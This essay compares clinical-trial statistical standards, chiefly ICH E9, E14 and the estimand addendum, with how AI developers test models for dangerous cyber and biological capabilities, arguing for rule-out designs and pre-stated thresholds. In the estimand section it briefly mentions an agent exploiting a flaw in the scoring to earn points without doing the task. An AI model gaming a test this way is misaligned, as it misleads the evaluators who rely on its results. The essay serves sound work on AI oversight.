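# Standards of Statistical Evidence in Drug Trials and in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

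## What ICH E9 governs and what dangerous-capability evaluations try to show

ICH E9 is a guideline on the statistics of clinical trials. Drug regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on it in 1998, and companies still follow it when they plan, run and analyse the trials on which a medicine's approval depends. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Drug trials and dangerous-capability evaluations both draw a broad conclusion from a limited sample, such as a few hundred patients or test questions, and the company behind the product usually has a stake in the result.

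They differ in what the company has to commit to beforehand. A drug sponsor, meaning the company or institute responsible for a trial, must say in advance what result would count as success. Under ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which is the text of E9, the sponsor writes the design and the main features of the analysis into a protocol before the trial begins, and only the analyses in that protocol can count as confirmatory. An AI developer usually need not say what result would count as dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. On numerical thresholds for dangerous capability, eight of the twelve scored 10% or less. Most companies promise to act on something like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. (Uplift is the improvement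 in a person's performance with a model compared with the same work without it.)

One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At least the elapsed time could be checked.

### How ICH wrote the guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings drug regulators and industry together to agree on common technical guidelines. It was a conference for 25 years before becoming a permanent council in October 2015, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Its six original sponsors were a regulator and an industry body from each of the European Union, Japan and the United States. By June 2026 it had grown to 25 members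 and 43 observers, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

The founders faced different technical requirements in each region, so a trial that satisfied one agency might not satisfy another. FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Draft Guideline on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1997) states that the purpose of a shared statistical text is to help a trial's analyses and conclusions gain general acceptance.

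ICH's steering committee decided in 1995 to add statistics to its list of guidelines. According to Lewis (1999), *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, an introductory note by one of the drafters, the working group had twelve statisticians. Each of the three regions supplied four, two from the regulator's side and two from industry. The group based its text on a European guideline of December 1994 and drew on a Japanese one of March 1992 and an American one of July 1988. Many other statisticians commented on the drafts, and the steering committee recommended the final text for adoption on 5 February 1998. Lewis claimed a very wide consensus, though not unanimity, and thought it was perhaps one of the widest ever reached on statistical method.

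E9 is an agreed set of principles. It prescribes no particular statistical test or procedure, and leaves the choice to the sponsor and a qualified statistician. Most of the text assumes frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it would give a wrong answer if the same trial were repeated many times. E9 also allows Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability and update it with the data, provided that the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions still hold under other assumptions.

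E9 is a guideline, not a law. Under the FDA notice, the draft did not bind the agency or the public, and sponsors could take another approach if it met the legal requirements. But ICH expects its regulatory members to implement the guidelines they adopt, so a sponsor who departs from E9 has to explain why to the regulators who decide on its application.

### Confirmatory and exploratory studies

The most useful distinction in E9, at least for readers outside medicine, is between confirmatory and exploratory trials. A confirmatory trial is adequately controlled, and its investigators state their hypotheses in advance and then evaluate them. The key hypothesis follows directly from the trial's main objective and doesn't change during the trial. As a rule, ICH expects confirmatory trials to support any firm claim that a drug works or is safe.

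Exploratory trials come earlier and are more flexible. They also need clear objectives, but investigators may change the design as results come in, explore the data, and choose which hypothesis to test after seeing some of the results. Such a trial can add to the total body of evidence, but it can't serve as the formal proof of efficacy, because a hypothesis chosen to fit the data will look good on those same data. Many trials have both confirmatory and exploratory parts, and the protocol must identify which is which.

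Readers of AI companies' safety reports often can't make that separation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations and proposed a checklist for chemical and biological tests. Its items include whether the report gives the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern, and whether the developer registered beforehand the conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Tom Reed and two co-authors, 2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 (OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro). All three reports, which predate the checklist, had gaps, notably in example test items and in the conditions under which testers tried to bring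 out the model's abilities.

A team looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet should do exploratory work, but it is a problem when a developer bases a formal claim of safety on that work.

### The statistical terms, through one drug trial

Suppose half of the patients with some infection recover within a week on their own, and a company believes its drug raises this to 70%. The company randomly assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo, then counts how many in each group recover within a week.

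The *null hypothesis*, which the company wants to argue against, is that the drug makes no difference. If the drug is useless but the drug group does well by luck, the company will reject a null hypothesis that is true. This is a *type I error*, and ICH gives 5% or less as the conventional limit on its probability. If the drug works but the drug group does badly by luck, the company will fail to reject a null hypothesis that is false. This is a *type II error*, and its probability is conventionally set at 10% to 20%.

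*Power* is the probability that the trial detects the effect if the effect is as large as the company supposes. It equals one minus the probability of a type II error. With 100 patients in each group and true recovery rates of 50% and 70%, the power is about 83%. With 20 in each group, it drops to about 25%, so about three out of four such trials would miss a drug that works well.

Now suppose the larger trial is over, and 52 patients recovered on placebo and 68 on the drug. The difference is 16 percentage points, but another 200 patients would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. It is a range that the analyst calculates by a method which, over many repetitions of the trial, would capture the true difference about 95% of the time. For two groups of equal size *n*, with recovery rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is

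(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

which here comes to 16 ± 13 points, or roughly 3 to 29. Zero lies outside the range, so the company can reject the null hypothesis. The interval also shows how little it knows about the size of the benefit, which might be trivial or very large.

In the small trial, say 10 of 20 patients recover on placebo and 12 of 20 on the drug. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −21 to +41. The company can't reject the null hypothesis, mostly because 40 patients were too few. It hasn't shown that the drug doesn't work, since the interval includes the 20-point benefit it was hoping for and even a benefit twice that size.

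### What evaluators test, and what depends on it

No one can ethically test whether an AI model helps people kill other people, so evaluators measure proxies. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a model that could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. Evaluators can use a score on biology questions as a proxy for whether the model can supply technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents. To assess whether it helps someone plan an attack, they can measure how much planning time it saves.

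The cheapest form of evaluation is the *question set*, or benchmark, which consists of a fixed list of questions, a marking scheme and often the scores of human experts for comparison. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological evaluations in developers' reports, and that they had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. SecureBio, an outside group that tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, reported results above every expert human score on its question sets. It is hard to tell what such results imply for the real world, because answering questions about laboratory work leaves out most of what makes the work difficult. Developers also alter the tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI,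 which turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open questions. This made the benchmark harder and more realistic, but an outsider can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well.

*Agent tasks* give the model tools and a goal, and the evaluator checks whether the model reaches it. Cybersecurity evaluations usually use Capture the Flag challenges, which are practice targets with a planted weakness. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong said that people design these challenges mainly for entertainment and training. Her team had plenty of easy ones but lacked very hard ones "at threshold", where success would itself be a sign of danger. GPT-5.5 also did well on SecureBio's own agent tasks, but the group called those results less conclusive than the ones from the question sets.

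In *expert red-teaming*, specialists probe a model freely and try to get harmful help out of it. They may find things that no fixed test would. But the result is a judgement, which might have been different with another specialist and another week of probing. Stelling and colleagues also found no company that committed to using such findings in its models of how harm could occur.

Among dangerous-capability evaluations, the *human uplift trial* most resembles a drug trial. Investigators give some participants the AI model, let the others work with ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. They often assign participants to the groups at random. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes such a trial on planning and acquiring a bioweapon.

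The results of these evaluations affect, first of all, whether and how a company releases a model. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and several of these define tiers of capability, such as "High" and "Critical". When evaluators conclude that a model has reached a tier, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, such as its security against theft of the model or its filters on dangerous requests. At the highest tier, it may have to halt further development. OpenAI has committed to doing so at its critical thresholds, but most of the twelve have made no clear and binding promise to stop.

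GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. Laws have nonetheless begun to rely on the frameworks. A developer can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A company that wrote "meaningful uplift" into its framework has considerable room to interpret what it committed to.

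### Where drugs and models differ

A drug trial usually aims to show that an effect exists. Unless it states otherwise, ICH E9 assumes that the aim is to show that a drug is superior to a placebo or another treatment. An AI developer who wants to release a model often has the opposite aim, to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

This reverses the incentives. Suppose the 40 people in the small trial were instead volunteers planning a laboratory procedure, 20 with an AI model and 20 without. Twelve succeed with the model and ten without it. The developer could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, even though the data are compatible with an uplift of 41 percentage points. A small, noisy trial wasted the drug company's money, but it lets the developer's model pass. If evaluators keep the drug trial's null hypothesis, that the product makes no difference,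 a *false clearance* (concluding that a model is below the danger threshold when it is not) becomes a type II error, which trial designers conventionally tolerate at rates of 10% to 20%. Rule-out designs fix this by starting from the presumption that the model is dangerous and requiring the developer to show otherwise.

Drug regulators face this problem when they assess side effects. The range of possible harms is very large and some are unforeseeable, so ICH concedes in E9 that confirmatory trials seldom give conclusive information on safety. For safety data, it prefers confidence intervals to hypothesis tests and warns that type II error is usually the greater concern. E9's strictest rules were developed for efficacy, but the question AI evaluators ask is closer to that of drug safety, where medical conclusions are less certain.

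The other difference is in what is being tested. A 50-milligram tablet is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, although patients vary and ICH asks sponsors to justify generalizing from trial subjects to the wider population. But the same AI model may score higher with a better prompt, more attempts, a search engine, or *scaffolding*, which is software that lets it plan and use tools over many steps. When a model scores low, as McCaslin and colleagues note, readers may not know whether it lacked the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or a safeguard got in the way. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off, which mostly rules out the last explanation. However, it had about a week, while people who mean harm can keep trying for as long as the model is available, with tools that may not have existed when the testers finished.

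*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the same model can also pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each already has a different share of what a harmful project needs. Yet companies often leave unclear whether their thresholds refer to the model alone or to the model together with its user and setting, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). A test with novices may therefore reassure people about a danger that comes mainly from experts. Ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied also scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes, such as a fall in the cost of bringing out a model's abilities, which can raise the risk from a model that has not changed since its evaluation.

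## Stating the claim: showing a capability is present or ruling it out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into computer networks without human help. It uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that experts build for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed on its hardest range, Zero Energy, while a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

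The successes prove more than the failures do. Once a model has broken into such a network, nobody can claim that it is unable to. But a model that has failed ten times might succeed on the eleventh. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model's success rate *p* is 10%, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. The highest success rate compatible with ten failures at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which is about 26%. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. A longer run of failures lowers this upper limit but never brings it to zero.

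AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished another of its ranges, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. A model with a 30% success rate will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have concluded that the range was still too hard. An attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

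Repeating a test only reduces errors due to chance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model may have the capability and still fail because it refuses the task or was given a broken tool. Further failures for these reasons, however many, would give evaluators no new evidence about what the model can do.

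Successes can mislead too. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but a setup error had given it a head start and no security team was watching the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Evaluators can read the log of a successful run to see how the model got in, but they have no log of attempts that nobody thought to make.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Companies still use the phrase, as in a framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues under which the company will test a model in depth if preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out" hazardous proficiency. They found no empirical argument in it that the testing is thorough enough to match what an attacker would do. In the quoted passage, the company also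 promises special prompting, extra training and tools only for the in-depth round, so a model that does badly in the preliminary round might never get them.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A *superiority trial* aims to show that a drug is better than a placebo or another treatment. Drug companies sometimes need to show instead that a difference is small or absent, and statisticians have developed methods for this. An *equivalence trial* aims to show that two treatments differ by too little to matter clinically. A *non-inferiority trial* aims to show only that a drug is not worse than an established one by more than a small amount.

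Section 3.3.2 of E9 covers trials meant to show equivalence or non-inferiority. ICH calls it vital that the protocol state this aim explicitly, which makes it harder for a sponsor to claim that two drugs are equally good after a failed superiority trial. The protocol must also specify a *margin*, the largest difference that would be clinically acceptable. The sponsor has to justify the margin on clinical grounds, and it should be smaller than the advantage the established drug showed in its own superiority trials. Otherwise a new drug could lack the established drug's entire benefit and still count as non-inferior.

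After the trial, the analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference. The trial shows equivalence if the whole interval lies between a lower and an upper margin. For non-inferiority, only the limit on the unfavourable side has to stay within the margin.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to an AI system, cites a medical example. The CAP-IT trial compared lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin with higher doses and longer courses in children with pneumonia. The investigators would accept the lighter treatment if the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the difference was below a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the lighter treatment passed, but it would have failed if the margin had been 3 points.

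Investigators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because any dataset will satisfy some margin if it is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin that the data would have satisfied for each of its null results, but does not claim equivalence on that basis. In one replication with a sample of 33, that margin was 0.43 standard deviations, so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

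ICH also says it is "inappropriate" to conclude that two drugs are equivalent just because a test found no significant difference between them. In the earlier example of the 40 volunteers, the interval reached +41 percentage points, so the evaluators could not have ruled out an uplift of 15 points.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the same warning and advises tying the margin to something concrete, such as an energy budget, instead of picking a round number. Some AI researchers already set a margin in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of 2 percentage points for one comparison of accuracy, kept it for all the later ones, and cites regulators' practice in non-inferiority trials. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities could use the same method, though choosing a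 margin is harder when the outcome is a possible attack and not a point of accuracy.

### Careless testing favours the reassuring answer

When patients in a superiority trial skip their tablets, they dilute the drug's effect and the trial may miss it, so carelessness usually hurts the sponsor. It tends to help the sponsor in an equivalence or non-inferiority trial. ICH warns in E9 that such a trial "is not conservative in nature", because many flaws in its design or conduct will bias it towards finding no difference.

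Suppose an established drug cures 80% of patients, a new one cures 60%, and 40% recover without treatment. The new drug is 20 points worse. Now suppose half of the patients in each group never take their tablets. The trial will show cure rates of about 60% and 50%, a difference of only 10 points. If the margin is 15 points, the inferior drug will probably pass a large enough trial.

ICH therefore asks sponsors to take special care in these trials to prevent dropouts, missing data and other departures from the protocol. In a superiority trial, the main analysis includes nearly all randomised patients, even those who did not follow the treatment, because this guards against exaggerating the benefit. In a non-inferiority trial, the same analysis can hide a real difference between treatments, so ICH wants sponsors to think carefully about its role. As a rule, they should also analyse the patients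 who kept to the protocol and discuss any disagreement between the two results.

A trial with no placebo group has a further problem. Two drugs may give similar results because both worked or because neither did, and the investigators cannot tell which from the trial alone.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same weaknesses. A time limit, a poor prompt or a marking script that misses correct solutions will lower a model's score, and the developer hopes for a low score. Suppose an agent would break into a network in 15% of attempts if the test software worked, but the software crashes half the time and the evaluators count each crash as a failure. They will see a success rate of about 7.5%. After 1,000 attempts, they could report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 9%, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error caused by the crashes.

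Some flaws in an evaluation make a model look more dangerous, as the head start on Zero Energy may have done. But a developer has a strong motive to find those flaws before it publishes, and less reason to look for flaws that make its model look safe.

### How E9 treats safety data

Nobody can set a margin in advance for every harm that a drug might cause, so ICH recommends description first for most safety data. Investigators record every adverse event, whether or not they think the drug caused it, usually in everyone who took at least one dose. They then report how often each kind of event occurred, with confidence intervals where these help. They may also calculate *p-values*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. When there are many laboratory measurements, p-values serve mainly to flag differences that deserve a closer look.

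With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. Statisticians can adjust for this, but adjusting makes it easier to miss a real harm, which ICH usually considers the worse error. To find rare harms, ICH recommends pooling data from everyone who has taken the drug. That gives the largest sample, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how many of the events would have happened without the drug.

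Much of the evidence on drug safety is not confirmatory, so it would be odd to demand confirmatory evidence for every observation in an AI company's report. But a specific claim, such as that one drug is as safe as another in a particular respect, still needs confirmatory trials. An AI developer makes a specific claim when it says that its model is below a stated threshold of danger, whereas a list of what its red-teamers found only describes safety data.

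### Ruling out an effect on heart rhythm

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. This lengthens the *QT interval*, a stretch of the electrocardiogram, and can lead to an abnormal rhythm called torsade de pointes, which is sometimes fatal. Several drugs were taken off the market because of it. The arrhythmia is too rare to count in an ordinary trial, so regulators look instead at the QT interval, corrected for heart rate.

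ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, recommends a dedicated study for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream, typically in healthy volunteers. Investigators compare the drug with a placebo at a series of times after the dose and take the largest average difference. The study is "negative" if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. A drug with an estimated effect of 4 milliseconds passes if the upper limit is 8, but not if the limit is 12 because the study was small or the measurements were noisy.

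ICH chose 10 milliseconds because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the arrhythmia, and an upper limit below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no greater than about 5. A drug that fails isn't necessarily dangerous, but the company will almost always have to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

The study must also have a fair chance of detecting an effect if the drug has one. Unless it would be unsafe, investigators should test the drug at several times the highest exposure they expect from normal treatment, because some patients will have unusually high levels in their blood, for example when another medicine slows the drug's removal.

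The other safeguard is a *positive control*, a treatment already known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the study can't detect moxifloxacin's effect, its failure to detect an effect of the new drug means very little. *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), an updated set of questions and answers from the US Food and Drug Administration, says that the interval for the positive control must lie above zero and that the study must be able to detect an effect of around 5 milliseconds. A control with a very large effect may not establish this, since a study could detect that effect and still miss a small one.

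Under the same document, a company can usually omit the positive control if it has tested the drug at about twice the highest exposure likely in patients. Some drugs, including many for cancer, are too toxic to test that way. If laboratory and animal studies of such a drug don't show a low risk, regulators are reluctant to conclude that it has no effect. An upper limit below 10 milliseconds then supports only the weaker claim that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds. AI evaluators who have had little time to bring out a model's abilities could likewise make a weaker claim than the one they had hoped for.

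FDA does enforce the requirement for high exposure. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, reviewed 424 QT study reports that the agency had assessed between 2016 and 2024. Among the companies that ended up running a full study with a positive control, 38 had asked to use the lighter method, and FDA had disagreed in 36 of these cases, most often because exposure was too low. (Companies whose requests succeeded mostly don't appear in this count, since they no longer needed a full study.)

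Ji and colleagues, who work at the FDA, note that no drug has left the US market because of torsade de pointes since the agency adopted these guidelines. E14 is probably only part of the reason, because companies have also become better at avoiding molecules that cause the problem. Some worry that companies may abandon promising drugs over a small change in the QT interval.

AI evaluators can copy much of this design, including the one-sided limit and, with some adaptation, the positive control. But ICH could set its threshold because regulators had a record of which drugs had caused the arrhythmia and how much they lengthened the QT interval. Nobody has a comparable record of how success on a cyber range relates to real-world damage.

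### Ruling out heart attacks from diabetes drugs

In 2007, a combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that the widely used diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Companies had developed diabetes drugs mainly to lower blood sugar and had tested them in fairly short trials with patients at relatively low risk of heart disease. In 2008, reviewers had data on only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events for three new drugs (FDA background document, 2018).

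FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set limits on the *risk ratio*, which is the risk of events such as heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death among patients taking the drug, divided by the risk in the comparison group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8, which ruled out an 80% increase in risk. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. This let patients get a useful drug while the company collected stronger evidence. An estimated ratio of 1.5 would not have reassured FDA, even if the upper limit was below 1.8.

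These limits required far more data. If 40 events split evenly between two groups of equal size, the estimated ratio is 1, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.86, so the drug fails even the looser test. The later trial of saxagliptin, one of the three drugs, recorded 1,222 events. An even split of that many events would give an interval from about 0.89 to 1.12.

By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials. None found an increase in the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, and some found a decrease. *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reports that FDA approved some of the drugs for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. In October 2018, the agency's advisers voted to continue the trials but improve them, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*.

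FDA then withdrew the uniform 2008 limits in a draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It cited the absence of any increase in these risks across the completed trials, and its advisers' view that trials after approval should depend on warning signs in a drug's own data, not on a "one-size-fits-all approach". FDA instead recommended that companies collect broad safety data, with at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials and enough patients who are older or have heart or kidney disease. It may still ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk when there is a particular concern.

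The completed trials also showed how narrow a successful rule-out claim can be. Saxagliptin did not raise the combined risk that its trial was designed to measure, but more patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, which was not part of that measure. FDA also noted more amputations in the trials of another drug, canagliflozin. Similarly, an AI developer that rules out skill at network intrusion has not ruled out dangerous capabilities in biology.

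FDA relaxed its rule after ten years of reassuring results from similar drugs. That decision doesn't justify skipping uniform rule-out tests for AI, because each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were a poor predictor of GPT-6 Astra's performance there.

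### A rule-out claim for an AI agent

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent and claims that it is not much use for breaking into networks. Evaluators set up a test range with intrusion tasks for the agent to attempt repeatedly. Before testing starts, they and the company agree that the claim means the agent's true success rate on such tasks, *p*, is below 10%.

Since the company wants to show that the rate is low, the null hypothesis has to be that it isn't:

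- Null hypothesis: *p* ≥ 10%
- Alternative hypothesis: *p* < 10%

The evaluators clear the agent only if they can reject the null hypothesis. A type I error now means clearing an agent whose success rate is really 10% or more, which is a false clearance. They limit the probability of this to 5%. A type II error is a *false alarm*, meaning that they fail to clear an agent that is in fact below the threshold. (For one-sided tests like this one, ICH prefers a stricter limit of 2.5% in E9. The 5% used here matches the one-sided interval in E14.)

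In practice, the evaluators calculate the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate and check whether it is below 10%. The table compares this with the more familiar approach of presuming the agent is safe and looking for significant evidence that its rate is above 10%. The figures assume that the attempts are independent.

| Successes | Upper 95% limit | Verdict if presumed safe | Verdict if presumed dangerous |
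|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | Cleared | Not cleared |
| 3 of 20 | 34% | Cleared | Not cleared |
| 0 of 40 | 7% | Cleared | Cleared |
| 10 of 200 | 8% | Cleared | Cleared |

The agent that got in on 3 of 20 attempts had a 15% success rate. An agent with a true rate of exactly 10% would do at least that well in about a third of such tests, so evaluators who presume safety don't have significant evidence that the tested agent's true rate is above 10%. Evaluators who presume danger can't clear the agent either, because its true rate might be as high as 34%.

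The agent in the last row broke in ten times, so it has the capability. The evaluators can still clear it, because they claimed only that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. That may not be very reassuring if attackers can try repeatedly. With a success rate of 8%, they would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 30 attempts.

Presuming danger also shifts the disadvantage of a small test to the company. An agent with a true success rate of 5% has only a 13% chance of failing all 40 attempts, and even one success raises the upper limit on its success rate to about 11%. A company with a safe agent would therefore usually fail a 40-attempt test, which gives it a reason to pay for a larger one.

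## Defining the quantity to be estimated

A company that claims its AI agent breaks into networks in fewer than 10% of attempts has to explain how it counts attempts that are neither genuine successes nor genuine failures. The agent may refuse to continue, the test software may crash, or the agent may find a flaw in the scoring and earn the points without breaking into anything. Evaluators can count such attempts as failures, accept whatever score they got, or leave them out, and this choice may determine whether the success rate is below 10%.

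Drug companies and regulators have a similar problem with patients who change treatment during a trial. In 2019, ICH adopted E9(R1), an addendum to E9, to deal with it. Under the addendum, a sponsor should define an *estimand* before designing the trial. An estimand is a precise description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate.

### The dispute over dapagliflozin

One trial compared dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, with a placebo. Investigators measured the change over 24 weeks in HbA1c, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high also received another medicine, called *rescue medication*, because leaving them on a placebo alone would have been unethical.

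The sponsors, Bristol-Myers Squibb and AstraZeneca, left out every measurement taken after a patient started rescue medication and used the patient's last earlier measurement instead. *Estimands* (Fletcher, 2015) explains that the sponsors were interested in the effect of the treatment originally assigned, which rescue medication can mask or exaggerate. An FDA reviewer reanalysed the data using all the measurements, including those taken after patients started rescue medication.

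*Why ITT analysis is not always the answer for estimating treatment effects* (Keene, Wright and colleagues, 2021) gives the results for the 10-milligram dose. Dapagliflozin lowered HbA1c by 0.66 percentage points more than placebo in the sponsors' analysis and by 0.45 points more in the reviewer's. Almost all of the gap came from the placebo group, where 9 of 75 patients had taken rescue medication, compared with none of the 70 on dapagliflozin. Including those nine patients' later measurements roughly doubled the placebo group's apparent average improvement, from 0.23 to 0.45 points, and so reduced the drug's apparent benefit by about a third.

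The lower figure raised doubts about dapagliflozin because it made the drug seem less effective than diabetes drugs already on the market. But Keene and colleagues add that it isn't clear how the trials of those other drugs had treated rescue medication. The comparison may have been between two different quantities.

Both sides had calculated correctly, but they were estimating different things. The sponsors were trying to estimate how well the drug works if nobody takes rescue medication. The reviewer was estimating what happens when doctors start patients on dapagliflozin and add other drugs as needed. Training slides from ICH (2021) describe these as different questions, "not two different answers to the same question", and point out that the sponsors had never stated which one they were asking. Bretz (2017), in *How the ICH E9 addendum around estimands may impact our clinical trials*,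 makes the related point that statisticians had argued for years about how to fill in missing data without recognising that some of it wasn't missing. Investigators had kept measuring the rescued patients' blood sugar until the trial ended.

### The five parts of an estimand

Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), the sponsor starts from the trial's objective, defines the estimand, and only then picks an *estimator*, the method of calculating an answer from the data. (FDA's version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), is non-binding, like E9 itself.) Before the addendum, the available data often determined which effect a trial estimated. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* found that sponsors mostly aimed to measure the effect regardless of later changes in treatment, but follow-up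 was often incomplete, and they most often ended up estimating the effect the treatment would have had without those changes.

An estimand has five parts. The table gives the FDA reviewer's version for dapagliflozin, along with a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Part | Dapagliflozin trial | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Dapagliflozin or placebo, plus rescue medication if needed | A version of the model, with its tools, safeguards and budget |
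| Population | Patients with type 2 diabetes | The networks that the claim covers |
| Variable | Change in HbA1c over 24 weeks | Whether the agent breaks in |
| Handling of intercurrent events | Use measurements from after the rescue | A rule for refusals, crashes and exploited flaws |
| Summary measure | Difference between the group averages | Average success, success within *k* attempts, or worst case |

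An *intercurrent event* is something that happens after treatment begins and either changes what the outcome means or leaves no outcome to measure. Examples are taking rescue medication and dying before the final measurement. ICH distinguishes these events from missing data, which are measurements that would have been useful but nobody collected, such as those missed after a patient moves away and stops coming to the clinic.

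ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and a sponsor can use different ones for different events in the same trial.

| Strategy | What the analyst does | Drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whether or not the event happened | Blood sugar at 24 weeks, including patients who took rescue medication |
| Hypothetical | Estimates the outcome as if the event had not happened | Blood sugar at 24 weeks if rescue medication had not been available |
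| Composite | Makes the event part of the outcome | Surgery counts as a bad result in a trial of a drug for nasal polyps |
| While on treatment | Uses the outcome up to the event | Relief of symptoms in terminally ill patients until they die |
| Principal stratum | Studies only the patients who would, or would not, have the event | Effect in patients who are able to tolerate the drug |

*Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2023) describes the real trial behind the nasal polyp example. Surgery removes polyps, which improves a patient's score. Under a treatment policy strategy, a patient whose treatment failed so badly that she needed surgery could have ended the trial with an excellent result.

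Other strategies can mislead too. The ICH slides describe a hypothetical drug that helps some patients but is so toxic to those same patients that they have to stop taking it. Nobody benefits in the long run, yet an analyst who chooses the wrong measurements could still report a positive effect. The problem with the principal stratum strategy is that nobody can observe how a patient on the placebo would have tolerated the drug. Comparing patients who finished the drug with those who finished the placebo doesn't solve this, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients.

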